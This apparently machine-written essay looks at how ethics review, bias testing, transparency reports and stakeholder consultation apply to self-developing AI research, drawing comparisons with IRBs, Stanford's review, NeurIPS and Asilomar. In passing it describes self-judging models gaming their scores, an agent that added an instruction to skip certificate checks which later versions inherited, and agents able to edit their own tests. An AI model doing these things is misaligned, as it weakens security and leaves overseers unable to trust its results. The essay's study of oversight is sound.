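# Ethical safeguards for research on self-developing AI: ethics review, bias testing, public reporting and consultation

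## Self-developing AI and the safeguards proposed for it

Self-developing AI is artificial intelligence that makes lasting changes to itself or does part of the research that produces a later version of itself. It was a thought experiment for most of the history of computing, but companies and university groups now work on it openly. Researchers, funders and companies have proposed safeguards, four of which are familiar from other fields: ethics review, bias testing, transparency reports and stakeholder engagement. These were developed for projects that people carry out at human speed. It is much less clear how well they fit a project in which the system under study keeps changing and does some of the research.

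The best-known form of self-developing AI is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one, up to full autonomy. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later added the condition that the system must get better at improving, not just score higher on some task. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this condition to the early 2000s.

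Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes Good's passage and asks what the "self" refers to. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the word as purely structural, meaning only that the process feeds back into itself. No single program has to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through people, AI agents, automated graders and computing infrastructure, as long as the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next.

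Companies define the phrase differently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) applies it to any process by which AI speeds up the development of future AI, which is already happening. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says "we are not there yet". Self-developing AI is the broader category and covers three different kinds of work.

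The clearest case of self-developing AI is an agent that edits its own tools, memory or code. An agent is a language model running in a loop, with software that lets it read files, run programs and keep notes. The agent can rewrite that software without changing the model. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran such a system, AIDE², unattended for eight days. It proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent's code, tested the working ones on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed budget, and kept a rewrite only if it beat the best version so far on scores hidden from the agent under test. It kept seven, and the final version matched or beat an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years on four outside benchmarks.

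A model can also train on data that it produced or judged. It writes many attempts at a problem, some signal picks out the good ones, and training on those changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that self-training works where a machine can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and degrades where it cannot. A model that judges its own attempts may learn to get high scores without getting better at the task.

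Some AI systems do the research behind the next model, and they need not modify themselves to do it. Agents write the code, run the experiments and monitor the training runs that produce a different model. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop in which better systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds better systems. They argue that if this loop compressed years of progress into months, society might have no time to adapt, people might lose control of the systems, and the systems' owners might escape the usual checks on power.

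### The improvement cycle

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides self-improvement into four steps. One of its examples is a coding agent that keeps submitting patches (small repairs to a program) without testing them.

1. The system diagnoses a limitation. It looks over its results and finds that it never ran the tests.
2. It proposes a change, in this case a new line in its own instructions that requires tests before submission.
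3. It evaluates the change on coding tasks held back for the purpose, and checks that nothing else has got worse.
4. It installs the change if the results are good enough. Every later task then runs under the new instruction.

Installation is what makes this self-development. A reminder that the agent uses once and throws away would not count.

Mistakes also become hard to remove when AI develops itself. Pu and colleagues report an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one AI agent rewrites another and can also rewrite its own method of doing so. The experimenters inserted tasks with irregular security certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. The rewriting agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of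 improvement on clean tasks.

In the patch example, only the agent's behaviour changes, while its way of improving stays the same. Pu and colleagues use notation to distinguish the two. The policy, *h*, is what the agent does when it works on a task. The inductive bias, *B*, is the set of choices that govern how it learns, such as the rule for selecting training examples. The update function, *U*, is the procedure for revising those choices. The coding agent changes *h* when it adds the instruction about tests. It changes *B* when it rewrites its selection rule to train on more corrected examples of missed tests. It changes *U* when it replaces its way of finding such rules, for example by searching among several candidates instead of adjusting a single rule according to failure counts.

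With *t* counting completed cycles, *E* for new experience, *F* for feedback on earlier attempts and *A* for the learning process, the whole thing comes to two lines:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*h*ₜ, *E*ₜ₊₁), run under *B*ₜ

(*B*ₜ₊₁, *U*ₜ₊₁) = *U*ₜ(*B*ₜ, *h*ₜ₊₁, *F*ₜ₊₁)

*U* stands on both sides of the second line. The procedure helps to produce its own replacement, and the replacement runs the next cycle.

The main AIDE² run does not seem to meet this demanding standard, because the same human-built agent wrote the proposals from start to finish. Srikanth and colleagues later put one of the discovered agents in that role. It also produced rewrites that passed, but the results were too noisy, and further runs too expensive, to tell whether it was better at improving agents than the human-built one. SICA, an older coding agent, does use the edited version of itself to write its next edits. Its score on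 50 software-repair tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 self-edits, but its developers did not compare it with an editor that stayed the same. Pu and colleagues rate the evidence from Hyperagents more highly because that team did make this comparison.

Recursion limits what a reviewer can check before approving a change. A reviewer can read a new instruction, but approving a new procedure for writing instructions means approving changes that do not exist yet. Pu and colleagues therefore want the earlier tests repeated once the revised procedure is in use.

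The problem gets worse if the system can also alter the test. Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish between "bounded self-refinement", which is judged by a fixed outside evaluator, and open-ended recursion, in which the criteria can also change. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain suggests that people might even ask for changing criteria, by giving each new AI the job of refining what counts as "better". Nearly all the papers in Chen and colleagues' survey describe the bounded kind. That is only mildly reassuring, since the most advanced work happens inside companies, and outsiders see what the companies choose to publish.

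### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, drew a simpler distinction between weak and strong recursion in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in November 2026. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. For example, smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the rails for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology can autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor, which as far as Ball knows has never happened.

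Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of the strong kind. The evaluator METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but Ball suspects that people did most of the specifying. Other accounts are consistent with his view. According to OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), AI does much of the work, including most of the coding at some companies, while people set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or release. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say they know of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

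The distinction makes the discussion more precise, but people working on a project may find it hard to tell which side of it they are on. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, imagines an AI that does all the work while people merely approve each step. They might stop understanding what they approve and let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges already tend to defer to a fairly simple program in familiar cases, engineers will find it harder to overrule a superhuman system about its successor. People would still formally be in charge of such a project. Ball wants human control "not just in name but in actual fact", so Ball and Conitzer may disagree mainly about how easily anyone could tell nominal control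 from actual control.

Self-development short of strong recursion also merits safeguards. Anthropic argues that progress would still compound even if AI never learned to choose good research problems, because each person would direct far more work than before.

### The four safeguards

Ethics review is any procedure in which people other than the researchers judge whether and how a project may proceed. The team describes its plans, and the reviewers approve them, ask for changes or refuse. The aim is to catch harm that the researchers have missed or have reasons to play down. The established form is the research ethics committee, known in the United States as an institutional review board, which must approve research on human participants before it starts. Srikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, note that these boards consider risks to participants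 rather than to society as a whole. Research on a program that rewrites itself may have no participants. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap?* calls the present role and scope of most research ethics committees insufficient for AI research.

Bias testing looks for two kinds of bias. Social bias is systematically worse treatment or representation of some groups of people. Testers look for it by comparing each group's results before and after a change, since the average can improve while one group's results get worse. Evaluator bias is a systematic error in the judge, human or AI, that decides which changes count as improvements. To find it, testers need a reference that the system cannot influence. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI system's skills and its evaluator developed together. When the researchers removed the fixed reference points, one measure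 returned a pass in almost every case. Both kinds of bias matter more in self-developing AI than elsewhere, because bias in one version can affect the data or choices used to produce the next.

A transparency report is a document in which a developer tells outsiders about its models, their risks and its safeguards. Chan and colleagues warn that, because developers use new research systems internally first, machines could take over a large part of AI research before anyone outside notices. Reports are meant to keep outsiders informed of such changes, but they have an effect only when readers act on them, as when a regulator writes a rule or a scientist contests a figure. Their usefulness also depends on what the developer includes. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much of their research the leading labs have automated, or on how much of their models' improvement comes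 from ideas produced by AI.

Stakeholder engagement means procedures for informing, consulting or sharing decisions with anyone who can affect the research or may be affected by it. Its purpose is partly practical, since outsiders may spot damage that developers overlook, and partly to make the research legitimate, since developers should not impose risks on people who had no say. NIST, the US standards agency, advises organisations to gather feedback from stakeholders and act on it. OpenAI has written that people everywhere need to understand where frontier AI is heading so that they can have "a meaningful voice" in it.

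That understanding is scarce even among specialists. In October 2026, at an event held by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. The suggestions ranged from fixing cyber vulnerabilities to making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer attributes this range to the participants having different futures in mind.

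### Three tests, and an invented project

Each of these safeguards works only if the people running it receive the information they need, act in time, and have the authority to change or stop the research. Satisfying only two of these conditions is not much use. For example, a well-informed committee that meets after the event can only record what happened.

Suppose a university team builds a coding agent similar to AIDE², which rewrites its own software. Over an eight-day run, the agent proposes about a hundred changes, and a fixed set of tests determines which ones it keeps. The ethics committee's form covers participants, consent and personal data, and the team can truthfully answer "none" to nearly every question. The committee therefore never learns which parts of itself the agent may edit, whether those include the tests, what the agent can reach on the network, or who can interrupt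 it. The team could explain all this in a page or two, but nobody has asked for it. The bias testers also lack information, because the agent's practice tasks contain no people, although someone may later use it to write software that sorts job applications.

An ethics committee approves the agent as it is at the start of a run, but the agent can be replaced several times before the run ends. In the AIDE² run, two replacements had arrived by the sixth proposal and seven by the eighty-fifth. A committee that meets monthly would see only the last of them. *Embedding ethics in artificial intelligence research*, from Britain's public research funder, UKRI, lists ethics review in several stages among the recommended reforms. That would help between runs, but hardly during one. The team's transparency report is in practice a published paper, which comes out months later. Of these safeguards, only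 an automatic bias test can keep up with the changes, since it can run every time the agent evaluates one.

The mismatch could be far larger at a company. Chan and colleagues consider a case in which AI takes over all AI research, current estimates of the returns to research hold, and no other bottleneck appears. They calculate that within about 18 months, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

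Authority over the project is more scattered than the paperwork suggests. The ethics committee can refuse the project or withdraw its approval, but it cannot stop the system directly. The doctoral student with the password to the computing cluster could stop the run, but their thesis depends on letting it finish. A bias test can block a bad change only if the team requires every change to pass before installation and denies the agent access to the test. The volunteers who maintain the open-source projects that would receive the agent's patches may well object if the team consults them, but the team is free to proceed anyway.

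## Ethics review before the research begins: committees, funders and conferences

Governments created research ethics committees to protect people from researchers, which explains most of what the committees can and cannot do about self-developing AI. In the United States, the founding document is the Belmont Report of 1979. A national commission wrote it after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which government doctors withheld treatment from Black men for decades to observe how the disease progressed. The commission set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (concern for people's welfare) and justice in deciding who bears the burdens of research. Many federal agencies apply these principles through the procedures in a shared regulation, the Common Rule.

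### How a research ethics committee works

A researcher who wants to study people first writes a protocol setting out what participants will go through, how they will consent and what will happen to their data. A committee of at least five people then judges it. *Protection of Human Subjects*, the eCFR's current text of the Common Rule, requires at least one member who works mainly in science, one who does not, and one with no ties to the institution. Members may not review projects in which they have a conflicting interest. The committee can invite outside experts, for instance on machine learning, but they cannot vote.

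The committee can approve the protocol, ask for changes or reject it. University officials may block a project the committee has approved, but they cannot overturn a refusal. Once the research is under way, researchers must report any change they want to make and wait for approval, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard to a participant. The committee reviews riskier studies at least once a year. It may also send an observer, and it may suspend or end its approval if the researchers break its conditions or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

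The rule has more authority than most safeguards proposed for AI, but it applies only to research with a human subject. It defines a human subject as "a living individual" about whom a professional or student investigator either collects data or samples by dealing with that person, or handles private information or samples traceable to them.

A second limit applies even when there are human subjects. In weighing a study's risks, the committee "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The rule gives effects on public policy as an example. For AI research, this clause excludes most of what people worry about. There is still a good case for it, because a committee that could block a study over its eventual influence on policy might suppress findings its members disliked, and hardly anyone can foresee a technology's effects early on.

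### How a self-modifying agent passes unreviewed

Take the invented university team again, with its coding agent that rewrites its own software. Its project goes through the Common Rule as follows.

1. The first issue is money. The rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so a company that pays for its own agent is generally outside it. When the agencies revised the rule, they declined to extend it even to clinical trials without federal funding, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). Suppose that the team has a federal grant.
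2. The project must count as research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. It clearly does.
3. There must be a human subject. The team is studying a program, and the program's logs contain code and test scores. For most projects of this kind, the review ends here.
4. The agent's practice tasks may come from public code repositories, which real people wrote. This rarely changes the answer, because the rule exempts the reuse of identifiable information that is already publicly available.
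5. The team might ask ten programmers to rate the agent's patches. The programmers are human subjects, but surveys are usually exempt if nobody can trace the answers to them, or if disclosure would not put their jobs, finances or reputations at risk.
6. Suppose that the survey is sensitive enough to need full review. The committee then checks the programmers' consent and privacy. It leaves aside what the agent may do to itself, and what happens when somebody else downloads it.

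Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, report that many American ethics committees decline to review AI research that does not directly involve human subjects.

The head of an agency may require whole classes of research that the agency funds to comply with some or all of the rule, even if it would not otherwise apply. In principle, an agency could use this power to cover research on self-modifying agents without new legislation. The rule would fit such research poorly, since nearly all its criteria for approval concern the treatment of subjects. Its requirement to report changes would be more useful, but would need adapting because a committee could not review every rewrite as it happened. The committee could instead approve a range of changes in advance, if it knew which files the agent could edit and whether they included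 the tests.

### The AI Scientist's ethics approval

A university committee approved one well-known experiment in automating AI research. The AI Scientist is a system that generates machine-learning research ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, tested whether its papers could get past human reviewers by submitting three to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, where they were among 43 papers under review. One received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. The other two fell short. The workshop was easier to get into than the main conference, accepting about 70% of submissions compared with 32%.

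The Behavioral Research Ethics Board of the University of British Columbia approved the study, and the conference's leadership and the workshop's organisers agreed to it beforehand. According to the published ethics statement, the participants were the peer reviewers. The researchers told them that a few submissions came from an AI, but not which ones, and let them opt out of reviewing any paper that might be AI-generated. The researchers withdrew all three AI-generated papers after the review, as the approved protocol required.

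This was a sensible way to treat reviewers who would spend unpaid hours on papers that no person had written. It also shows how few things trigger an ethics review. Lu and colleagues themselves list much wider concerns about the technology: it could overwhelm peer review, inflate researchers' credentials, reuse people's ideas without credit, eliminate scientists' jobs, or carry out unethical or dangerous experiments. The published ethics statement addresses none of these beyond the experiment itself, and it doesn't mention any review of the system's construction, the code it wrote and ran, or the public release of its software.

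Lu and colleagues planned the withdrawal both to protect the reviewers and to avoid setting a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had agreed on standards for disclosing and evaluating it. They chose to consider this wider effect, and writing the withdrawal into the protocol made it a condition of the study. But if they had judged the papers only with the automated reviewer they also built and tested, there would have been no human reviewers to protect and perhaps no application to the board, even though the same system could have produced the same papers.

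### Can the committees be reformed?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, considered whether committees could take on these wider questions. Its report distinguishes harm done in the course of research, the integrity of the research, and its broader effects on society. Committees traditionally deal only with the first. The institute held workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions in 2021, interviewed eight experts and reviewed the literature. It identified six challenges:

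- Members are often unpaid volunteers without the time or training to assess AI, and researchers tend to see the committee as a compliance exercise.
- The traditional principles assume a researcher who meets a participant, whereas AI researchers often work with data about people they never meet.
- Principles written specifically for AI research are still taking shape, and committees apply them inconsistently.
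- Projects that span several institutions may face several reviews with different standards.
- Committees judge a project before it starts, although many harms appear only later and are hard for one committee to predict.
- Corporate committees rarely disclose their procedures or decisions.

These findings come from people who know the system well, but they do not measure how often committees miss something. The institute does cite some controversial projects that passed institutional review, including image-recognition systems whose developers claimed they could detect homosexuality or criminality from photographs. It also notes how quickly AI research becomes a product, with the first companies selling images generated from text less than a year after the initial research appeared. A committee that waits for a project's effects to become clear may therefore act only after products based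 on the research are on sale.

The institute recommends that committees ask for statements about a project's effects on society and review high-risk projects more than once, for example during data collection and again at publication. It also recommends that committees include people from more disciplines and people with experience of the problems at stake, and that members be paid for their time. For self-developing AI, repeated review seems the most promising of these ideas, but data collection and publication are the wrong times for it. The important decisions come when the team gives the agent permission to edit something new or lets it start another run.

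Oxford University has since tried to revise its own system. In *Ethics Review of AI research*, Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025) describe a half-day workshop held in March 2024 for researchers, ethicists and members of the university's committees. The participants were more satisfied with the existing system than the Ada Lovelace Institute had been. They agreed that its principles still applied to AI and that its procedures were a good starting point. Some warned that treating every project that used AI as high-risk would cause pointless delays when AI played only a minor part.

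They worried that the best AI technique for a study might change between the committee's approval and the start of work, so they suggested a "rolling review" for projects likely to change substantially. They also proposed a panel of specialists whom committees could consult, a register of studies that develop or use AI, training for committee members and criteria for judging which kinds of AI research are high-risk. Oxford's central committee is setting up the panel and the register, and is monitoring applications to see whether rolling review would be useful.

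Oxford's optimism and the institute's pessimism conflict less than they seem to. A network for AI in health and care helped to organise the workshop, and research in that field usually involves patients, whom a committee knows how to protect. The participants found it much harder to recommend anything about AI's effects on society and the environment, and suggested that funders or other bodies might be better placed to judge them. Rolling review would not solve this problem either, because Kerasidou and colleagues have in mind changes that researchers make to a project, not changes that a system makes to itself.

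### Stanford's review for effects on society

Stanford University had already begun reviewing ethics at the funding stage. Its Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, covers projects that apply for money from the university's AI institute, whether or not they involve human subjects. Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the review, chose the funding stage because nearly every researcher needed grants, while most AI research at Stanford went ahead without a committee's approval.

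Applicants submit a statement of a page or more with their proposal. In the first part, they describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second, they set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design follows them. The organisers added the second part after early applicants named risks and then argued that they were unlikely. Applicants are also asked to consider what would happen if someone else built on the work, or if a company outside their control copied it. Under the Common Rule, committees should not consider consequences of this kind.

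The funder first picks proposals on scientific merit. At least two panel members then read each one, including one from a field close to the project and one from a different discipline. The first panels drew on departments ranging from computer science and medicine to history and philosophy. Each reader sends comments and rates their concern from 1 to 5, but applicants never see the rating. The panel meets to discuss the worrying cases, clears some proposals and asks the other applicants to respond. They continue by email or in person until the panel is satisfied or gives up. The panel then makes a recommendation, and the funder, which keeps the final decision, releases the money.

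One proposal was for AI tutors in schools. The panel asked whether they would replace teachers, which students the training data would represent, and what the system would learn to maximise. A tutor rewarded for keeping students engaged for a long time might concentrate on those who were easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the tutors on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room, to test them with diverse groups, and to work with experts on educational equity. The question about the reward is also worth asking the team with the coding agent, because any fault in the scoring will affect what a system learns if it keeps whatever scores well.

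The panel was easier to satisfy in another case, which involved a device to detect stress at work. The applicants themselves warned that oppressive employers or repressive governments might use the device for surveillance, but they offered only a promise to take privacy seriously, so the panel asked for specific design features. After a discussion, the applicants described how they would protect the data and promised to explain their privacy measures, and why these mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this. A promise about future papers may influence other researchers, but it does little to restrain a company that later sells the device.

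#### What changed in the first year

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and it eventually supported every project. The organisers regard refusal as a last resort. The figures alone don't show whether the exchange made each project good enough to fund or the panel was reluctant to refuse anyone.

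In 26 of the 35 small projects, the panel raised issues that the applicants had missed. The most common were harm to particular groups (11 projects), the involvement of relevant people in the design (eight) and possible misuse (eight). Applicants had most often written about whether their data were representative.

It is harder to tell whether the research itself changed. In a survey of the seed-grant researchers, 58% of the responses indicated that the process had influenced the project's design. Four of the six researchers whom the panel had asked to respond (67%) reported an influence, as did 11 of the other 20, so this request made little visible difference. Writing the statement and reading the comments may have helped, or the researchers may have been polite about the process because it was attached to their funding.

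The interviews covered 15 projects. Four researchers could name something they had changed, and two of these described significant changes. One, an engineer studying buildings, was considering making privacy the main research question. Six others expected the review to influence their work but were at too early a stage to say how. Five reported no change. One of these five said the comments might have helped, but they concerned data the team had already collected, even though the review took place before funding.

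All this evidence is self-reported. The organisers did not measure what the researchers thought or did before the review, and had no comparison group without a review. Researchers from about a third of the projects did not answer the survey, and a few participants had applied to the programme because of the review, so they probably cared about ethics already. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. A stronger test would compare the original proposals with the finished projects and check whether the researchers kept their promises.

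#### After five years

By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, and the review's organisers described what they had learned in a letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic science (Stanford HAI, 2024). Researchers originally had to write the statement from a blank page and asked for more guidance, so it now comes with a template that prompts them to consider whose interests the project leaves out and what happens if the tool fails.

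The organisers also recommend coaching researchers over gatekeeping. One team was building an algorithm to predict which new chemicals would be toxic. The examples in the template helped the researchers realise that others could use the algorithm to design poisons. They first promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel urged them to go further. They consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and came back for help. The review's staff then began work on a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is the letter's best example of a review leading to something new, and it depended on the researchers wanting help.

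The letter advises the NSF to build on its current grant process. Applicants already write about how their research might benefit society, so the agency could ask about harm in the same place and add one or two reviewers with the right expertise to its existing panels. This would be cheaper than a separate board and would reach far more projects. The letter gives no new measurement of how much research the review has changed.

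Bias came up in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and the worsening of inequality in 60%. The other common risks were privacy, faulty tools, the exclusion of affected communities and user error. None of these seven risks involves a system that keeps changing after the panel has approved it. The university team could write a thoughtful statement about biased hiring software and malicious hackers without mentioning that its agent can edit its own tests. Adding a prompt to the template about what the system may change about itself and who can stop it could fix this.

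The panel would still see the project only before the funder released the money, when it would have real influence, and then in an annual report, when it would have much less. A funder could keep more influence by paying in stages, with each payment depending on how the agent had developed, although this would also help only between runs.

#### Larger funders

Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme from 2014 to 2020, made ethics review a routine part of funding on a much larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how this worked in two of its main grant schemes. Every applicant filled in a checklist of ethics issues, and those who declared an issue had to explain it in an annex. Two or more independent experts then screened proposals that were in line for funding, and serious or complex cases received a fuller assessment.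 In one scheme, staff first looked at proposals that raised no immediate issues and decided whether they needed screening. This system can handle many proposals, but a checklist directs attention to the issues its designers thought of.

The Future of Privacy Forum (2019), a think tank, listed the choices involved in designing a review board for AI, including whether a single board should handle everything from language software to superintelligence, whether it should be local, national or international, and whether it should have the power to stop research. Stanford later chose a local board that covers all kinds of AI and can make recommendations. This arrangement suits a university with a cooperative funder on campus, but it provides no obvious leverage over a company that pays for its own research.

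### Impact statements at conferences

Conferences have a different kind of leverage, because researchers need to publish. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, covering its ethical aspects and its consequences for society. Authors who thought this did not apply to them could say so. Reviewers could flag papers that raised ethical concerns, and the organisers recruited specialists to review them.

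The organisers received more than 9,000 submissions that year and reported that 13 with strong technical reviews went to the ethics reviewers. The organisers rejected four of these on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions such as removing a problematic dataset or discussing the risks more clearly.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos analysed a sample of statements from 2020 and found that those about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment differed widely in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. Such a study can show what researchers are willing to write about, but not whether the requirement changed how anyone designed an experiment. Most of the researchers had probably finished their experiments before they started on the statement. Bernstein and colleagues criticise conference requirements in general for taking effect only at the end of the research,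 when the team has already settled on its data, models and methods.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021 and introduced a checklist on which authors state, among other things, whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society. Reviewers can still flag a paper for ethics reviewers, who advise the conference organisers, and the organisers decide whether to accept it. This is probably a better use of time than thousands of short essays, many of them written to accompany papers on abstract mathematics, but the review still takes place after the research is done.

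A conference would review the university team's work months after the run, when the paper and code might well be online. Reviewers could deny the doctoral student a publication, a serious loss for the student, but they could not recall the agent. A company has less to lose, since it can announce its results on its own website or keep them private. Conferences can do more when researchers approach them early. The AI Scientist's developers did so, but they had to ask because the conference was part of their experiment.

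### How biologists review dangerous research

Molecular biologists faced a comparable problem in the 1970s, when they learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Some feared they might accidentally create a bacterium that spread disease or cancer. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to hold off on certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

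They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each type of experiment. The precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets and restricted laboratories, or biological, chiefly weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants wanted the most dangerous experiments to wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines and made compliance a condition of its grants. Local biosafety committees applied the guidelines. The NIH relaxed them as experience showed that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared.

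People who want AI researchers to regulate themselves usually cite Asilomar. It showed that scientists can stop their work, agree on precautions and start again. But the organisers kept the agenda narrow, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic modification of human beings. The meeting was also mostly scientists discussing accidents in their own laboratories, so we can learn little from it about how to settle a dispute over what a technology is for.

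Later pauses were more contentious. In 2012 influenza researchers suspended experiments that made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals, after two such studies caused alarm. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible, and asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. It ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such proposals. The review considered only a handful of projects in the following years. Critics complained that researchers and funders could too easily decide that a project fell outside the definition of work that needed review.

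A broader American policy, published in 2024, was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump signed an executive order that again halted federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy. Institutions that break the order's rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The order also directed officials to plan for controlling research done without federal money, which earlier policies mostly did not cover. Even in biology, there has been no settled answer for decades on which experiments are too dangerous, and policy changes with the government.

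Still, biological review has had more force than anything comparable in AI, partly because of funding. The NIH paid for so much of the research that a condition on its grants reached most of the important laboratories. In 1975 there was also almost no biotechnology industry to object. The most advanced work on self-developing AI happens inside competing companies that fund their own research, so a pause in federal grants would stop university teams but not the companies.

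Biologists also work with physical materials. A dangerous virus has to be stored somewhere, and American law requires laboratories that hold certain pathogens to register and allow inspections, whoever pays for the research. By contrast, anyone with a copy of an agent's code can run it elsewhere, and a rewritten version may differ from a harmless one by a single line. An agent can also rewrite its own code much faster than biologists can run an experiment.

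Finally, the participants at Asilomar knew what the hazard was. They disagreed about how likely a modified bacterium was to escape, but they all understood what it would mean for one to infect a laboratory worker, and they could rank experiments accordingly. AI researchers have no such ranking for self-modification, and the suggestions in Conitzer's working group were too varied to supply one. Agreeing on a hazard gives reviewers a starting point, although biologists' later arguments over gain-of-function research show that it does not guarantee agreement on a definition.

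The contrast is weaker for the largest AI projects. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide, and few organisations can afford them. These chips are AI's closest equivalent to a registered freezer. A reviewer who could withhold them would have at least as much power as the NIH had in 1976. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie ethics review to resources their own teams compete for, such as new staff. Computing time would be another obvious candidate, but the companies decide who gets it, so this kind of review would have to operate within them.

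## Review inside AI companies and the power to stop a project

An AI company can review its own research more closely than any university committee could. Its staff can read the logs during a run, question the engineers and shut off the computers. But internal review lacks independence, because the company usually chooses the reviewers and may lose money if it follows their advice. The main arrangements for internal review differ in who appoints the reviewers, what they see and whether they can refuse to approve research.

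### Advisory boards

An advisory board is a group of outsiders who comment on a company's plans. The company picks the members, decides what to show them and doesn't have to follow their advice.

In March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight members, most of them academics, planned to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

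The dispute was about who sat on the council. People had little else to judge, since Google had not given the members a particular project to examine or a decision to make. A council with a clear job might have survived, or at least prompted a more useful debate.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, gave its AI ethics board a larger role. The board advised against face recognition on body cameras in 2019, and the company agreed. In spring 2022 the members voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, soon announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, although board members had urged the company to hold back. Nine of them resigned, and Axon paused the project.

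The resignations achieved what the vote had not. But a member can resign only once, and the company then has no reason to show that person its work. The threat of resignation also depends on public attention. An armed drone in a classroom is easy to picture, but few people would follow a dispute over whether a coding agent may edit its own tests.

OpenAI announced its own advisory board, the Frontier Risk Council, in December 2025. Its members are experienced cybersecurity practitioners who work closely with the company's teams, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. They may catch technical mistakes that Google's council would never have heard about, but they still only advise.

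### Directors, trustees and staff

A committee of the company's directors has more authority. OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and Reuters' *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* (2024) lists the chief executive, Sam Altman, among the directors leading it. Altman would have helped review decisions he had a large part in making. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety.

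The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Management briefs the committee on the tests of major models. These briefings may be enough to judge a launch planned weeks ahead, but they are less useful when a training run goes wrong overnight. Directors also can't question problems they haven't heard about.

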